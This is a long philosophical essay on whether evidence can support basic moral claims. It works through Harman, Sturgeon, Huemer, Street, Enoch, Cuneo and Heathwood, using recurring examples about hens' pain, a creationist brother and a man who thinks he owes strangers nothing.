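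Scientists do need background assumptions, though, and these can make a great difference. Sober and Steel derive their result that similarities favour common ancestry from five assumptions, and describe a case where one of them fails. In a rough version of that case, using colours, two species of beetle are both red. Their ancestors had a 49% chance of being blue, a 49% chance of being green and a 2% chance of being red. One line of descent turns red if it starts out blue, the other turns red if it starts out green, and both stay red if they start out red.

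If the two species had the same ancestor, both can be red only if that ancestor was red, which has a probability of 2%. If they had separate ancestors, each has a 51% chance of being red, so the probability that both are red is about 26%. Here the similarity is 13 times as likely if the species had separate ancestors.

Arthur's need for a background principle therefore doesn't by itself make moral reasoning different from biology, but biologists can test their assumptions by studying how colours change from one generation to the next. It is much harder to see how Arthur could test his. He could investigate whether countries with thoughtful voters have fewer wars and famines, but this would support his principle only if he also assumed that wars and famines are bad. Nearly everyone assumes that, so people can often settle a moral dispute by looking at the facts, but this doesn't work when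 they disagree about the assumption itself.

### How much does a hen's pain count?

Leila and Hugh agree about everything that happens on a poultry farm, including how badly and for how long hens in cramped cages suffer. Leila thinks pain matters equally whoever feels it, while Hugh thinks a hen's pain matters a hundredth as much as the same pain in a person.

If Leila and Hugh disagreed about whether hens feel pain, they could look for evidence. Suppose lame hens preferred feed containing a painkiller. That would be more likely if the hens were in pain than if they weren't, so it should change the mind of anyone who doubted that hens feel pain. But Leila and Hugh both expect lame hens to behave this way. Any observation they might make about hens is exactly as likely on her view as on his, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

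Suppose their friend Omar is undecided, and gives odds of 3 to 2 in favour of Leila's view. Each observation multiplies his odds by 1, so after a thousand observations they are still 3 to 2. Women's work in public office could change Arthur's mind because he had tied his moral view to a factual claim, but Leila and Hugh have no factual disagreement for evidence to settle.

It doesn't follow that their views are equally reasonable. The hypothesis of a creator who happened to want exactly the patterns we find also predicts the same observations as common descent, and Miriam should still reject it because it was so improbable to begin with. Leila might make the same complaint about Hugh's view, since he had no more reason to choose a hundredth than a ninetieth. But Hugh needn't insist on the exact figure. He can just say that a hen's pain matters much less than a person's, and he hasn't adjusted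 this view to escape any evidence.

Leila could also argue that her view is simpler. Scientists often prefer the simpler theory when the evidence doesn't favour either, and simplicity may also be some reason to prefer one moral belief to another. If Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays also believes that such pain doesn't matter, we can criticise that belief for containing an exception that nothing supports. The epistemic route therefore has an advantage over the instrumental one, even if we can't criticise what he wants on that ground.

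Simplicity does little to support Leila's view, however, because the view that nobody's pain matters is just as simple. If Edna thinks that only acorns matter, her view is as simple too. If Carl believes that nobody owes anybody anything, his belief is simpler than most people's morality.

A realist might answer that the observations should include people's moral intuitions, such as Omar's feeling that cruelty to hens is serious. These could support Leila's view, but only if people are more likely to have them when her view is true.

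### Truth, evidence and access

The creationism argument applies to Carl only if moral claims can be true. If Carl's remark that he owes strangers nothing only expresses an attitude, as expressivists think, then it isn't a hypothesis that evidence could make more or less probable. *Moral Bayesianism* reports experiments that give some support to treating it as a hypothesis. They tested whether people's moral judgements follow the rule that the probability that one of two incompatible claims is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. In this respect, degrees of moral judgement resembled degrees of belief more than degrees of desire. This suggests that people treat morality as something they can be more or less sure about. But people are also more or less sure about their horoscopes, so the experiments don't show that any moral claim is true.

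Even if moral claims can be true, following the evidence might lead us to reject all of them, as it leads us to reject astrology. *The Reliable Route from Nonmoral Evidence to Moral Conclusions* argues that empirical discoveries can support moral conclusions, but allows that the data might favour anything from a particular realist theory to error theory. Carl could welcome evidence for error theory.

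We also have to assume that something counts as evidence for basic moral claims, and that we have access to it. In *Choose*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that people's moral views change in response to evidence. Someone who expects future evidence to make her more confident should already be more confident, so a rational person's opinions shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. Hanson thinks moral views usually don't change in this unpredictable way, and that rational updating can't explain why cultures differ so much at any one time. This is a reason to doubt that most people got their moral views by weighing evidence, but it gives us little reason to think there is no evidence to weigh, since cultures have also disagreed widely about where animals came from.

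Another difference is that willingness to follow the evidence can seem wrong in moral matters. *(Im)moral theorizing?* (2023) discusses an objection by Matthew Bedke and Max Hayward to non-naturalists, who think that moral facts exist but aren't the kind of fact that science studies. They must apparently be ready to become less sure that torturing babies is bad if they get the right evidence about these facts. We admire a biologist who would give up common descent if the evidence turned against it, but we may be horrified by someone who would reconsider whether torturing babies is bad. Still, the objection is that this readiness is immoral, which is different from being irrational. A non-naturalist can also reply that she is ready to change her mind only in principle and never expects to find such evidence.

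LessWrong Wiki's *FAQ*, which is now out of date, reported that most users considered religion a settled issue, but it advised newcomers to consider doing "lots of homework" before arguing for "a universally compelling morality". These attitudes are consistent if "universally compelling" means able to persuade every possible mind. Evidence against creationism doesn't persuade every mind either, as the Australian medical students show. So evidence could support the claim that Carl ought to help the starving even if nobody could persuade him of it.

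## What could count as evidence for a basic moral claim?

If no discovery about hens can show whether Leila or Hugh is right about how much a hen's pain matters, their undecided friend Omar's best evidence may be his own feeling that cruelty to hens is serious. Some philosophers think such feelings are evidence about morality, while others think they are evidence only about the person who has them.

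### From "is" to "ought"

People often cite Hume to argue that evidence can't help Omar at all. In book 3 of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume complains that moralists describe God or human affairs and then suddenly start saying what people ought to do. He finds it inconceivable that they could deduce the second kind of statement from the first. Philosophers call this the is-ought gap and usually take it to mean that purely factual premises never entail a moral conclusion. "Hens suffer in cramped cages" doesn't entail "We ought not to keep hens in cramped cages" unless we add a moral premise, such as "We ought not to make animals suffer for the sake of cheap eggs."

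In 1960, the logician Arthur Prior offered a counterexample to the view that we can't deduce moral claims from facts. If tea-drinking is common in England, it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. If this "either-or" sentence is a moral claim, we have deduced a moral claim from a fact. If it isn't, we can combine it with the factual claim that tea-drinking is not common in England, and deduce that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. Charles Pigden replied in 1989 that the "ought" in Prior's first deduction is irrelevant to its validity, since we could replace "ought to be shot" with "are hedgehogs" and the deduction would still be valid. He thinks there is a gap between "is" and "ought" only because we can never deduce a substantial conclusion about something our premises don't mention, whether that is morality or hedgehogs.

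So the gap limits what we can deduce, but evidence can support a claim without entailing it, as the evidence for common descent does. Someone who doubts morality but trusts biology therefore needs a different argument, one "peculiar to morality" (MIT OpenCourseWare, *What's your evidence?*, 2005). It would have to show that facts don't even count as evidence for basic moral claims.

### The proton and the cat

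The best-known argument of this kind is in Gilbert Harman's *Ethics and observation* (1977). It starts with the principle that we should always choose to have five people alive and one dead rather than the reverse. If a doctor can save either five accident victims or one who is more badly injured, she should save the five, which seems to confirm the principle. But suppose five patients each need a different organ, and a healthy man in Room 306, who has come in for routine tests, could supply them all. The principle implies that the doctor should cut him up, which seems to refute it.

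Harman points out that we have only compared the principle with our own reactions. Physicists do thought experiments too, but they can also test their theories against the world. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." We explain his thought partly by his training and partly by supposing that a proton caused the trail. If his training alone explained the thought equally well, his observation would not be evidence of a proton.

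Suppose a passer-by sees some children pour petrol over a cat and set it alight, and immediately thinks that this is wrong. To explain her thought, we need to assume that the children really are burning a cat and that she has a certain moral outlook, perhaps from her upbringing. We don't seem to need to also assume that burning the cat really is wrong.

Harman thinks a moral principle can explain why it is wrong for children to burn a cat, but not why someone who sees them judges it to be wrong. Even if the children burn the cat because it is wrong, their belief that it is wrong is what motivates them. He considers whether ethics might be more like mathematics, since numbers don't affect our senses either. But physicists need mathematics to explain what they observe, so their observations support it indirectly, while nobody seems to need ethics to explain observations.

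If Harman is right, Omar would be just as likely to feel that cruelty to hens is serious whether or not it is. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, so his feeling would not change his odds on Leila's view.

### Do moral facts explain anything?

Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts explain a great deal. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* presents his test, if an assumption is irrelevant to explaining a fact, the fact would still have been true had the assumption been false. If the children hadn't been doing anything wrong, they would have been doing something else, such as washing the cat, and the passer-by wouldn't have condemned it. If Hitler hadn't been morally depraved, he wouldn't have ordered the extermination of the Jews. If slavery had been less bad, it would have caused less suffering and the movement against it would probably have grown more slowly.

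Sturgeon assumes that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. Harman, though, may have wanted us to imagine that the children burn the cat just as before, but that burning it isn't wrong. Sturgeon admits that the passer-by might then condemn them anyway. He replies that if physicists were badly wrong about what causes vapour trails, the man at the cloud chamber would likewise still think he had seen a proton. Sturgeon concludes that ethics is no worse off than physics.

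Something can pass Sturgeon's test without explaining anything. If the barometer hadn't fallen this morning, there would have been no storm this afternoon, because the air pressure would have been higher. But falling barometers don't cause storms. Harman objected in 1986 that wrongness might likewise accompany certain natural features of an act while having no effects of its own.

Harman isn't a sceptic himself. *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin* (Cline, 2015) explains that he identifies moral properties with properties we can describe in other terms, as we identify water with H₂O. Wrongness can then explain whatever the other property explains. Sturgeon thinks moral facts can explain things without such a reduction, just as a toothache explains why someone rings the dentist even though we can't identify pain in general with any single kind of brain state. He adds that if we dismissed moral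 explanations because the underlying natural facts are enough to explain what happens, we would also have to dismiss explanations that mention DNA or people's thoughts, since facts about particles are enough in those cases too.

This is a good defence of moral explanations, but it doesn't help Omar much. To apply Sturgeon's test, we have to decide what would make an act not wrong, and we use our existing moral views to do so. The test therefore doesn't favour either Leila's or Hugh's explanation of Omar's feeling. Leila will say that he feels as he does because the hens' pain matters a great deal, while Hugh will say that he is responding to the pain itself and overestimating how much it matters.

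Cline raises a related difficulty. The most convincing moral explanations use words like "oppression", as in the claim that racial oppression caused protests in apartheid South Africa. According to the philosopher Pekka Väyrynen, such words don't themselves mean that anything is bad, and we pick up the disapproval from the context. If Väyrynen is right, even someone who saw nothing wrong with oppression could accept this explanation. Cline thinks explanations that use only words like "good" and "wrong" are much less plausible.

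### Trusting how things seem

One can also question Harman's assumption that a claim must explain the evidence for it. In *Against Explanationist Skepticism Regarding Philosophical Intuitions*, Pust (2001) states the principle behind it, which is roughly that you are justified in believing a claim only if it is about what judgements you make or helps to explain why you make them. But nobody needs this principle to explain anyone's judgements, so by its own standard nobody is justified in believing it. Harman could restrict it to claims about the physical world, but he would then need another reason to apply it to ethics.

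In *Moral Confirmation vs. Moral Explanation*, McGrath (2021) also separates confirming a claim from using it to explain something. She argues that observations could support moral claims even if moral facts had no effects. A falling barometer illustrates how this might work. Its fall is evidence of a coming storm, but the storm can't explain the fall because it hasn't happened yet. Low pressure, however, explains both the reading and the storm, and Omar may want to know what connects his feelings with the moral truth in a similar way.

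Michael Huemer thinks Omar doesn't have to answer this before trusting his feelings. In *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005), he argues that if something seems true to you, you have some justification for believing it unless you have a reason to doubt it. This justification is defeasible, meaning that further evidence can outweigh or undermine it. A stick half in water looks bent, which is a reason to think it is bent until you touch it or learn about refraction. Huemer defines an intuition as the way something seems when you think about it, before you reason your way to a view. His examples include the intuitions that enjoyment is better than suffering and that it is unjust to punish someone for a crime he didn't commit.

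Critics object that we can check what we see by touching things, whereas we can only check an intuition against other intuitions. Huemer can answer that we also have to use our senses to check our senses. This is true, but we can use our senses to make risky predictions that turn out right, and it is hard to think of anything similar for moral intuitions about hens.

Huemer's view gives us a way to argue with Carl, who believes that nobody owes strangers anything. If Carl thinks about Singer's pond and it seems obvious to him that the passer-by ought to save the child, he has some evidence against his own belief. But if nothing like this has ever seemed true to him, Huemer's principle may support his indifference instead.

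### Reflective equilibrium

Suppose that Carl does think the passer-by ought to save the child. He now has to change his mind about either the case or the principle. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls recommended adjusting our principles and our judgements about cases to each other until they fit, a state he called reflective equilibrium. Carl might proceed like this:

1. He keeps his judgement about the pond and changes his principle to "We owe help only to strangers who are nearby."
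2. He imagines seeing a child drown on a screen, hundreds of miles away, when he could drain the pond by pressing a button. He thinks he ought to press it, so he gives up the new principle.
3. He tries "We owe help only when nobody else can give it." He then imagines ten adults standing round the pond doing nothing, and thinks that each of them ought to help.
4. He could now accept something like Singer's principle. Or he could decide that his judgement about the pond was sentimental, and go back to believing that nobody owes strangers anything.

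Harman notes that scientists face the same choice when a theory conflicts with an observation, and sometimes decide that the observer made a mistake. Rawls wanted us to begin with "considered judgements", leaving out those we make when we are frightened or stand to gain. Rawls's restriction counts against Carl's original belief, because that belief saves him £100.

A consistent creationist could defend his view the same way. When he learns about fossils, he can decide that Noah's flood buried them, and when he learns about the shared genetic code, he can add that God chose to use the same code for all living things. His beliefs then fit together, but he is no nearer the truth. Richard Brandt objected to Rawls in 1979 that making our beliefs more coherent doesn't make them more credible unless some of them were credible to begin with.

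Norman Daniels defended a "wide" reflective equilibrium, which also includes our scientific beliefs and what we know about how we came to hold our views. The creationist would then have to take account of all of biology and of the rules of probability, which lower the odds of a hypothesis tailored to the evidence. Creationism would remain improbable even if he made his beliefs consistent.

This is a good reply about the creationist, because what he sees in the fossils doesn't depend on his trust in Genesis. It is less clear what would correct a person with strange moral judgements in the same way. In 2010, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagined someone whose considered judgement is that we must occasionally kill people at random. He might revise his other moral views to fit this one and know as much biology as anyone. To say he has gone wrong, we have to say that he started with the wrong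 judgements, and that some judgements deserve more trust than others from the beginning.

### Street's dilemma

Wide reflective equilibrium also requires us to consider how we came to make the moral judgements we do, and evolution is part of the answer. Bogardus (2016), in *Only All Naturalists Should Worry About Only One Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, quotes Darwin's suggestion that if people grew up as hive bees do, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters.

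Street (2006), in *A Darwinian dilemma for realist theories of value*, uses the influence of evolution to argue against moral realism. Her argument is roughly:

1. Evolution has greatly influenced our moral judgements. People who thought they had reason to feed their children left more descendants than people who thought they ought to starve them.
2. According to realists, moral truths don't depend on our attitudes. Either evolution's influence on us has some relation to these truths, or it has none.
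3. If it has none, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if evolution had led us to mostly true judgements.
4. If it has some relation, the realist must explain what it is. He might say that our ancestors survived better because they could recognise moral truths. But we can explain why they came to value feeding their children without supposing that this judgement was true. It was enough that it made them feed their children.

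In a passage quoted in University of Notre Dame teaching material, Street compares a realist who relies on evolution to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer. Antirealists avoid the problem because they hold that what is valuable depends on what we value, so it would be no coincidence that the two roughly match.

Street's argument doesn't help Carl if he believes that he owes strangers nothing and that this is a fact independent of anyone's attitudes. People who gave their food to distant strangers probably left fewer descendants than people who kept it for their families. Carl therefore has at least as much reason as Ruth to suspect that he holds his belief because of evolution and not because it is true.

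### Can we debunk some intuitions and keep others?

Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene use evolution more selectively. Most people would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but wouldn't push a man off a footbridge to stop it, although one person dies to save five in both cases. In 2001, Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains as they considered such dilemmas, and found that cases like pushing the man produced more activity in areas associated with emotion. Singer suggested in 2005 that we react strongly to pushing because our ancestors could kill one another only at close range, whereas killing by pulling a lever became possible too recently for us to have evolved a similar reaction. He concludes that we should disregard the reaction to pushing, but can keep the thought that five deaths are worse than one, which he attributes to reason.

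Selim Berker objected in 2009 that the brain scans add nothing to Singer's argument. To dismiss our reaction, Singer has to assume that it makes no moral difference whether we kill someone by hand or with a lever, and this is itself a moral intuition. Bogardus objects instead that, unless Singer thinks we grasp moral truths directly, his own reasoning about numbers must also depend on some conscious impression that an evolved mind produced. Our conviction that death is bad, for example, is just what we would expect evolution to give us.

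Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer answered in 2012 that at least Sidgwick's principle of impartiality survives. They propose that we can trust an intuition if it remains convincing on careful reflection, if other careful thinkers agree with it, and if we can't plausibly explain it as the product of evolution or some other process that has nothing to do with truth. Evolution might make us care about our relatives and people who return favours, but it is hard to see why it would make anyone care equally about all strangers. The egoist's principle fails their test, since evolution would favour creatures who thought they had special reason to look after themselves. They therefore think they have resolved Sidgwick's conflict between egoism and impartiality.

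If their argument works, it undermines Carl's best excuse. But Guy Kahane points out that the impartial principle requires us to promote people's good without specifying what is good for them. If we add that pleasure is good and pain is bad, we rely on beliefs that evolution can easily explain. The impartial principle may also have an indirect evolutionary explanation. Perhaps our ancestors evolved sympathy for their families and an ability to notice arbitrary distinctions, and later philosophers used that ability to conclude that limiting sympathy to family was arbitrary. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could reply that reasoning about ethics should involve noticing arbitrary distinctions, but Carl doesn't agree that the distinction between himself and a stranger is arbitrary.

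### Enoch's third factor

David Enoch, in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), accepts that evolution has shaped our moral judgements and that moral facts have no effects. He uses a third factor to explain why our judgements often match the facts. Evolution favoured judgements that helped our ancestors survive, such as the judgement that they ought to feed their children. If survival is at least somewhat good, such judgements will often be true. The judgements and the facts then match without either causing the other, as a falling barometer and a storm do.

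Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, argues similarly about pleasure and pain. If pleasure is usually good, evolution has led us in roughly the right direction by making us believe it is. If it isn't, the realist should admit that most of our moral judgements are mistaken. The realist doesn't have to posit a coincidence in either case.

The obvious objection is that Enoch assumes a moral truth to explain how we know moral truths. He replies that we do something similar when we use our eyes to learn the optics that explains why we can trust them. He admits that it is still slightly lucky that evolution favoured something good, and counts this against his view.

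But other creatures could use the same argument. E. O. Wilson and Michael Ruse imagined that we had evolved to live like termites, dwelling in darkness and eating our dead, and that we regarded this as beautiful and moral. A philosopher among such creatures could assume that eating the dead is good, and infer that evolution had guided her species well. Enoch's reply shows that a realist's beliefs can fit together, but it won't reassure anyone who already doubts them. Carl may be willing to agree that survival is good anyway. If so, he should probably admit that it would be good for the starving family to survive, though this doesn't yet commit him to paying for it.

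### Which principle do the debunkers need?

Bogardus complains that people who offer these arguments rarely say which rule about knowledge we break by trusting our evolved judgements. He considers several candidates:

- Sensitivity: you know something only if you wouldn't have believed it, using the same method, had it been false. Moral judgements may well fail this test, but so do some perfectly good beliefs. If jurors have fingerprints, witnesses and a DNA match, they can reasonably dismiss the theory that someone planted all the evidence. Yet they would also have dismissed it if it had been true.
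- Safety: you know something only if your method couldn't easily have led you astray. Smith looks at the world's most accurate clock, which is working perfectly, and sees that it is 8:22. An isotope near the clock could have decayed at any moment and frozen it at 8:22. She might easily have looked just after that happened, but Bogardus thinks she still knows the time.
- Non-accidentality: you know something only if it is no accident that you are right about it. Suppose molecules in a swamp come together by chance to form a perfect copy of an accurate watch. It is an accident that the watch is right, but someone who relies on it seems to know the time.

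Not everyone will share Bogardus's intuitions about the clock and the watch. He thinks a better debunking argument starts from disagreement. If my thermometer reads 70 degrees and yours reads 80, I can't prefer mine just because it is mine. The same is true if I learn that my thermometer could easily have read 80 in the same room. If we had evolved differently, we would have trusted different moral feelings just as firmly, and it is unclear why our actual feelings should be a better guide.

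Bogardus thinks this argument threatens only people who believe all our moral judgements depend on evolved feelings or some other intermediate mental state, not those who think we can see some moral truths directly by reason or that God reveals them to us. But he finds direct moral insight hard to reconcile with naturalism, which he understands as relying only on the methods of science. Naturalists must therefore give up moral realism, accept a kind of insight that fits badly with their other views, or stop being naturalists.

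The appeal to insight has a weakness, because the termite philosopher may also be convinced that she simply sees that eating the dead is right. Bogardus can reply that she is mistaken and we aren't, and that may be true, but Omar still needs a way to tell whether his feeling about hens is an insight.

### When the experts disagree

Real people also disagree with us about morality. Suppose two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill equally, and one works out that they owe £43 each while the other gets £45. Each should be less confident in their answer until they have checked it. If philosophers who have studied ethics for decades still disagree, perhaps each of them should be less confident too.

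David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers about moral realism in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which 1,785 people answered. About 62% accepted or leaned towards realism, and 26% accepted or leaned towards antirealism. In their 2009 survey, the figures were 56% and 28%. The 2020 survey covered a broader group of philosophers, so the increase in support for realism may not mean that anyone changed their mind.

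Philosophers disagree even more about which moral views are correct. In 2020, about 37% favoured virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism. 48% thought it permissible to eat meat, while 27% supported vegetarianism and 18% veganism. By contrast, when the Pew Research Center surveyed members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 2014, 98% said that humans have evolved over time.

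Lack of agreement doesn't show that there is no truth to find, because the evidence might just be hard to assess, or people might have interests at stake, as many meat-eaters do. A realist can also point out that surveys ask about controversial questions. If Bourget and Chalmers had asked whether it is wrong to torture children for fun, almost everyone would presumably have said yes. Philosophers also disagree about how much disagreement should lower our confidence, so anyone who thinks it should lower it a lot ought to be less sure of that view.

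Harman (2015), in *Moral relativism is moral realism*, instead thinks that moralities are real in something like the way that languages are, and compares moral relativism with the relativity of motion. A passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the platform, and there is no further fact about which she is really doing. If morality is like this, Leila and Hugh may both be right relative to their own moralities. Dogramaci (2021) argues that the inference from disagreement to relativism fails on some of the leading theories of how our concepts get their content.

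A relativist can't call Carl's view false in the way that creationism is false, since Carl may be right relative to his own morality. On a realist view, Carl has something to learn from the survey. He is unlikely to have better evidence about what we owe to strangers than everyone who has spent a career on such questions, and many of them think he owes strangers something. He should therefore become less sure that he doesn't, even if he has never felt any inclination to help.

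## If there are reasons for belief, are there moral reasons too?

Carl could still answer that he doesn't care what the evidence shows about his duties, since nothing he wants depends on it. But a creationist could say the same about evolution, and in his case it sounds like a poor excuse for ignoring the evidence.

Suppose Miriam has given up creationism because of the shared bones and genetic code. Her brother Gideon knows about this evidence too, and agrees that it makes common descent far more likely than separate creation. He still believes in separate creation, and avoids thinking about the evidence for long. He has no use for biology, the belief keeps him on good terms with his family, and he says he doesn't care whether it is true.

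Brunero, in *Rationality and Normativity*, points out that people rarely respond to criticism this way. Someone who hears that his belief defies the evidence may argue back, but it would be odd for him to agree and add, "So what?" He could easily say that about fashion, which requires him not to wear socks with sandals. If Gideon can't shrug off the evidence as he could shrug off fashion, we can argue:

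1. Gideon has a reason to give up his belief.
2. Giving it up would serve nothing he wants.
3. So some reasons don't depend on what people want.

Instrumentalism is a view about action, so this doesn't strictly refute it. But many people are instrumentalists because they doubt that any reason could apply to someone regardless of what he wants, and Gideon's reason would be categorical in this way.

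### Mackie's objection and Cuneo's reply

J. L. Mackie made the best-known case against categorical reasons in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). Cowie's *Good News for Moral Error Theorists* (2015) gives a version of it. If you see a stranger being gratuitously cruel and judge that he ought not to be, you assume that he has a reason to stop even if he wants to go on and local custom allows it. But nobody has reasons of that kind, the argument goes, so your judgement is mistaken, and so are all our other moral judgements.

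Mackie thought such reasons would be "queer", meaning unlike anything else in the universe and detectable only by some special faculty. Elson (2021) reports in *Companions in Guilt* that Mackie found it "in the end less paradoxical" to deny that anything is morally wrong than to accept such reasons.

Terence Cuneo replied in *The Normative Web* (2007) that Mackie's objection would also do away with epistemic facts, such as the fact that a belief is justified or irrational. Philosophers call this a "companions in guilt" argument, because it defends one suspect by pointing to another that we aren't willing to convict. In outline:

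1. Whatever philosophers find objectionable about moral facts is equally true of epistemic facts.
2. So if it rules out moral facts, it rules out epistemic facts too.
3. But there are epistemic facts. Gideon's belief, for example, really is unjustified.
4. So it doesn't rule out moral facts.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Normative Web* lists six features that Cuneo discusses. The examples here are about people already familiar:

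| Supposed problem | Moral example | Epistemic example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral facts depend on other facts | Two acts can't differ only in that one is wrong | Two beliefs can't differ only in that one is unjustified |
| Moral reasons motivate by their nature | Seeing that the child is drowning should move the passer-by | Seeing the evidence should move Gideon |
| They apply whatever we want | Carl ought to give though he doesn't care | Gideon ought to change his mind though he doesn't care |
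| They don't fit a scientific picture of the world | No instrument detects wrongness | No instrument detects irrationality |
| They explain little | We can explain why people condemn cruelty without assuming it is wrong | We can explain why people criticise Gideon without assuming he is irrational |
| People disagree about them endlessly | Is it wrong to eat meat? | Is it reasonable to believe in God? |

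The second and last rows are the most doubtful. We can't form beliefs at will, so reasons for belief don't seem to motivate us as reasons for action do. Cuneo answers that the two kinds of reason overlap, since moral reasons can affect what we should believe and epistemic reasons can affect what we should intend. Disagreement about morality also seems much more common than disagreement about evidence. Cuneo thinks the two kinds of disagreement are closely connected, because moral disputes often involve disputes about human nature or whether a religion is credible.

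Cuneo defends step 3 mainly by pointing to how much we would lose by rejecting it. In the 3:16 AM interview *Normative Webs, Thomas Reid and Liturgy*, he says that denying that any belief could be irrational or justified has a very high "price tag".

If this argument works, it removes an objection to moral reasons, but it doesn't establish that there are any. Similarly, if someone claims that there are no yetis because no large animal could live so high in the Himalayas, showing him a yak refutes his argument but doesn't show that yetis exist. Cuneo argues for a stronger conclusion, that moral realism is true. His first premise is that if there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts either. That premise needs more support than a list of features the two kinds of fact share, because there might be no moral facts for some reason unrelated to those features. Even if Cuneo is right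 about moral realism, the moral facts might include that Carl may keep his £100, or that a hen's pain hardly matters.

### Does evidence bind us only because we want the truth?

An epistemic instrumentalist holds that evidence gives us reasons only because true beliefs help us get what we want. On this view, Gideon's reason to give up creationism depends on his goals, just as his reasons for action do, so it isn't categorical and can't be used to defend categorical reasons in ethics.

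Hilary Kornblith defends a version of this view, arguing that you need true beliefs to get almost anything you want. Edna can't collect acorns if she is wrong about where oak trees grow. But then Gideon's reason depends on whether biology is useful to him, and it may never be.

Thomas Kelly attacked epistemic instrumentalism in "Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality: A Critique" (2003). Suppose you are about to see a thriller and would much rather not know how it ends. Someone leaving the cinema says loudly that the gardener did it. You now have a very good reason to believe it, even though you didn't want a true belief about the ending and having one will spoil your evening. Kelly also mentions questions that nobody cares about, such as whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed. If you come across strong evidence that he was, you have a reason to believe it even if you never had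 any interest in the matter.

The instrumentalist could reply that we can't tell in advance which truths will be useful, so we do better to follow the evidence as a general policy. This may be true of truths about Russell's hands, but you already know that you don't want to hear how the film ends. Your wants give you a reason to cover your ears, but if you hear the stranger's remark anyway, your wants don't affect what it is evidence for.

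Cuneo also argues that what we are justified in believing doesn't vary with our goals, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates this with a variant of one of his examples. A man has the goal of always thinking the worst of a certain woman. He then sees her rescue children from a fire and can't help believing she is brave. The belief frustrates his goal, yet it seems entirely justified.

Following the evidence isn't always the best way to get true beliefs either. Weber (2024), in *An argument for moral evidentialism*, discusses a seriously ill scientist who will keep making discoveries for many years if she survives. If believing that she will recover helps her to survive, that belief will probably bring her many more true beliefs later. But that benefit isn't evidence that she will recover. So even if she only wants as many true beliefs as possible, the belief that best serves her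 goal may not be the one the evidence supports.

Cowie draws the opposite conclusion from cases like Russell's hands. If what you believe about them makes no difference to anyone, he thinks the evidence counts in favour of the claim being true but not in favour of your believing it. He compares evidence to law. In a country with unjust laws, you may have a legal reason to do something terrible but no genuine reason. Likewise, a reason that comes from the rules of belief may matter only if you have some further reason to follow those rules.

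Cowie is surely right that nobody has to spend time forming beliefs about Russell's hands. But someone who has seen good evidence that Russell was left-handed and concludes that he was right-handed has made a mistake, even if the question doesn't interest him. The instrumentalist can agree, and say that this person has broken the rules of belief much as a chess player breaks the rules by moving a rook diagonally. But people who call Gideon irrational usually mean more than that he isn't playing a certain game.

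### Good old Charlie

This dispute is related to recent work on evidentialism, the view that what we should believe depends only on our evidence. In *Against the newer evidentialists*, Thorstad discusses philosophers who grant that it may sometimes be rational, all things considered, to believe something against the evidence, perhaps to be a loyal friend or to stay confident. They hold that epistemic rationality is separate and depends only on evidence. If so, Gideon might be sensible to keep his belief for his family's sake and still be epistemically irrational. Cuneo needn't deny this, since a reason can exist even when other reasons outweigh it.

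One of these philosophers, David Christensen, imagines a man called Charlie, who eats a bar of soap every morning, though it always tastes terrible and makes him sick. Today he believes that, from now on, soap will taste great and improve his health, so he concludes that today's bar will taste great, and eats it. If a belief is rational when holding it would have the best expected consequences given the person's other beliefs, then Charlie's belief about today's soap seems to be rational, because another silly belief supports it. To avoid this, we could ask which beliefs his evidence suggests will serve his goals, but Christensen points out that we are then relying on evidential support after all.

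This is a problem for anyone who hopes to explain evidence entirely in terms of goals, because we need evidence to know what will serve our goals. Thorstad accepts the account Christensen arrives at, but denies that it commits us to a separate epistemic rationality. He adds that a theory of what we should believe can mention evidential support even if such support isn't itself normative. Likewise, a doctor's rule about when to prescribe a drug may mention blood pressure, which is just a physical quantity.

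### Heathwood on evidence and probability

Chris Heathwood believes in irreducible moral facts and would have liked Cuneo's argument to succeed. But in *Epistemic Reductionism and the Moral-Epistemic Disparity* (2018), he argues that it fails because epistemic facts, unlike moral facts, reduce to ordinary facts. When we say that a claim is reasonable for someone to believe, we may just mean that it is likely to be true given her evidence.

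Suppose Sally thinks there was a 30% chance of rain last night. Rain would certainly have left the streets wet, and without rain there was a 5% chance that something else would have. In the morning she sees that they are wet. Writing R for rain and W for wet streets:

P(R | W) = 0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.90

Now imagine Sally says, "Given everything I know, it very probably rained, but it wouldn't be reasonable for me to believe that it did." Heathwood thinks she sounds confused, like someone who doesn't understand what an uncle is and says that Joe isn't one because his sister's only child is a girl.

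Moral claims seem different. Suppose two philosophers agree that a bully enjoys his victim's pain, but one thinks this pleasure is good in itself and the other thinks it is worthless. One of them must be wrong, but neither seems confused about what "good" means. This is a form of G. E. Moore's open question argument, from *Principia Ethica* (1903). For any natural property, someone who knows that a thing has it can still sensibly ask whether the thing is good. Heathwood concludes that we can define "reasonable belief" in terms of probability but can't define moral words in natural terms.

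Critics have looked for exceptions to definitions like Heathwood's. Being in your office today raises the probability that you will die there today, but Rach Cosker-Rowland denied in 2013 that it gives anyone a reason to believe you will. Heathwood thinks it gives a very weak reason. Someone convinced that you will die in your office today is irrational, but he would be even more irrational if he knew you weren't going there.

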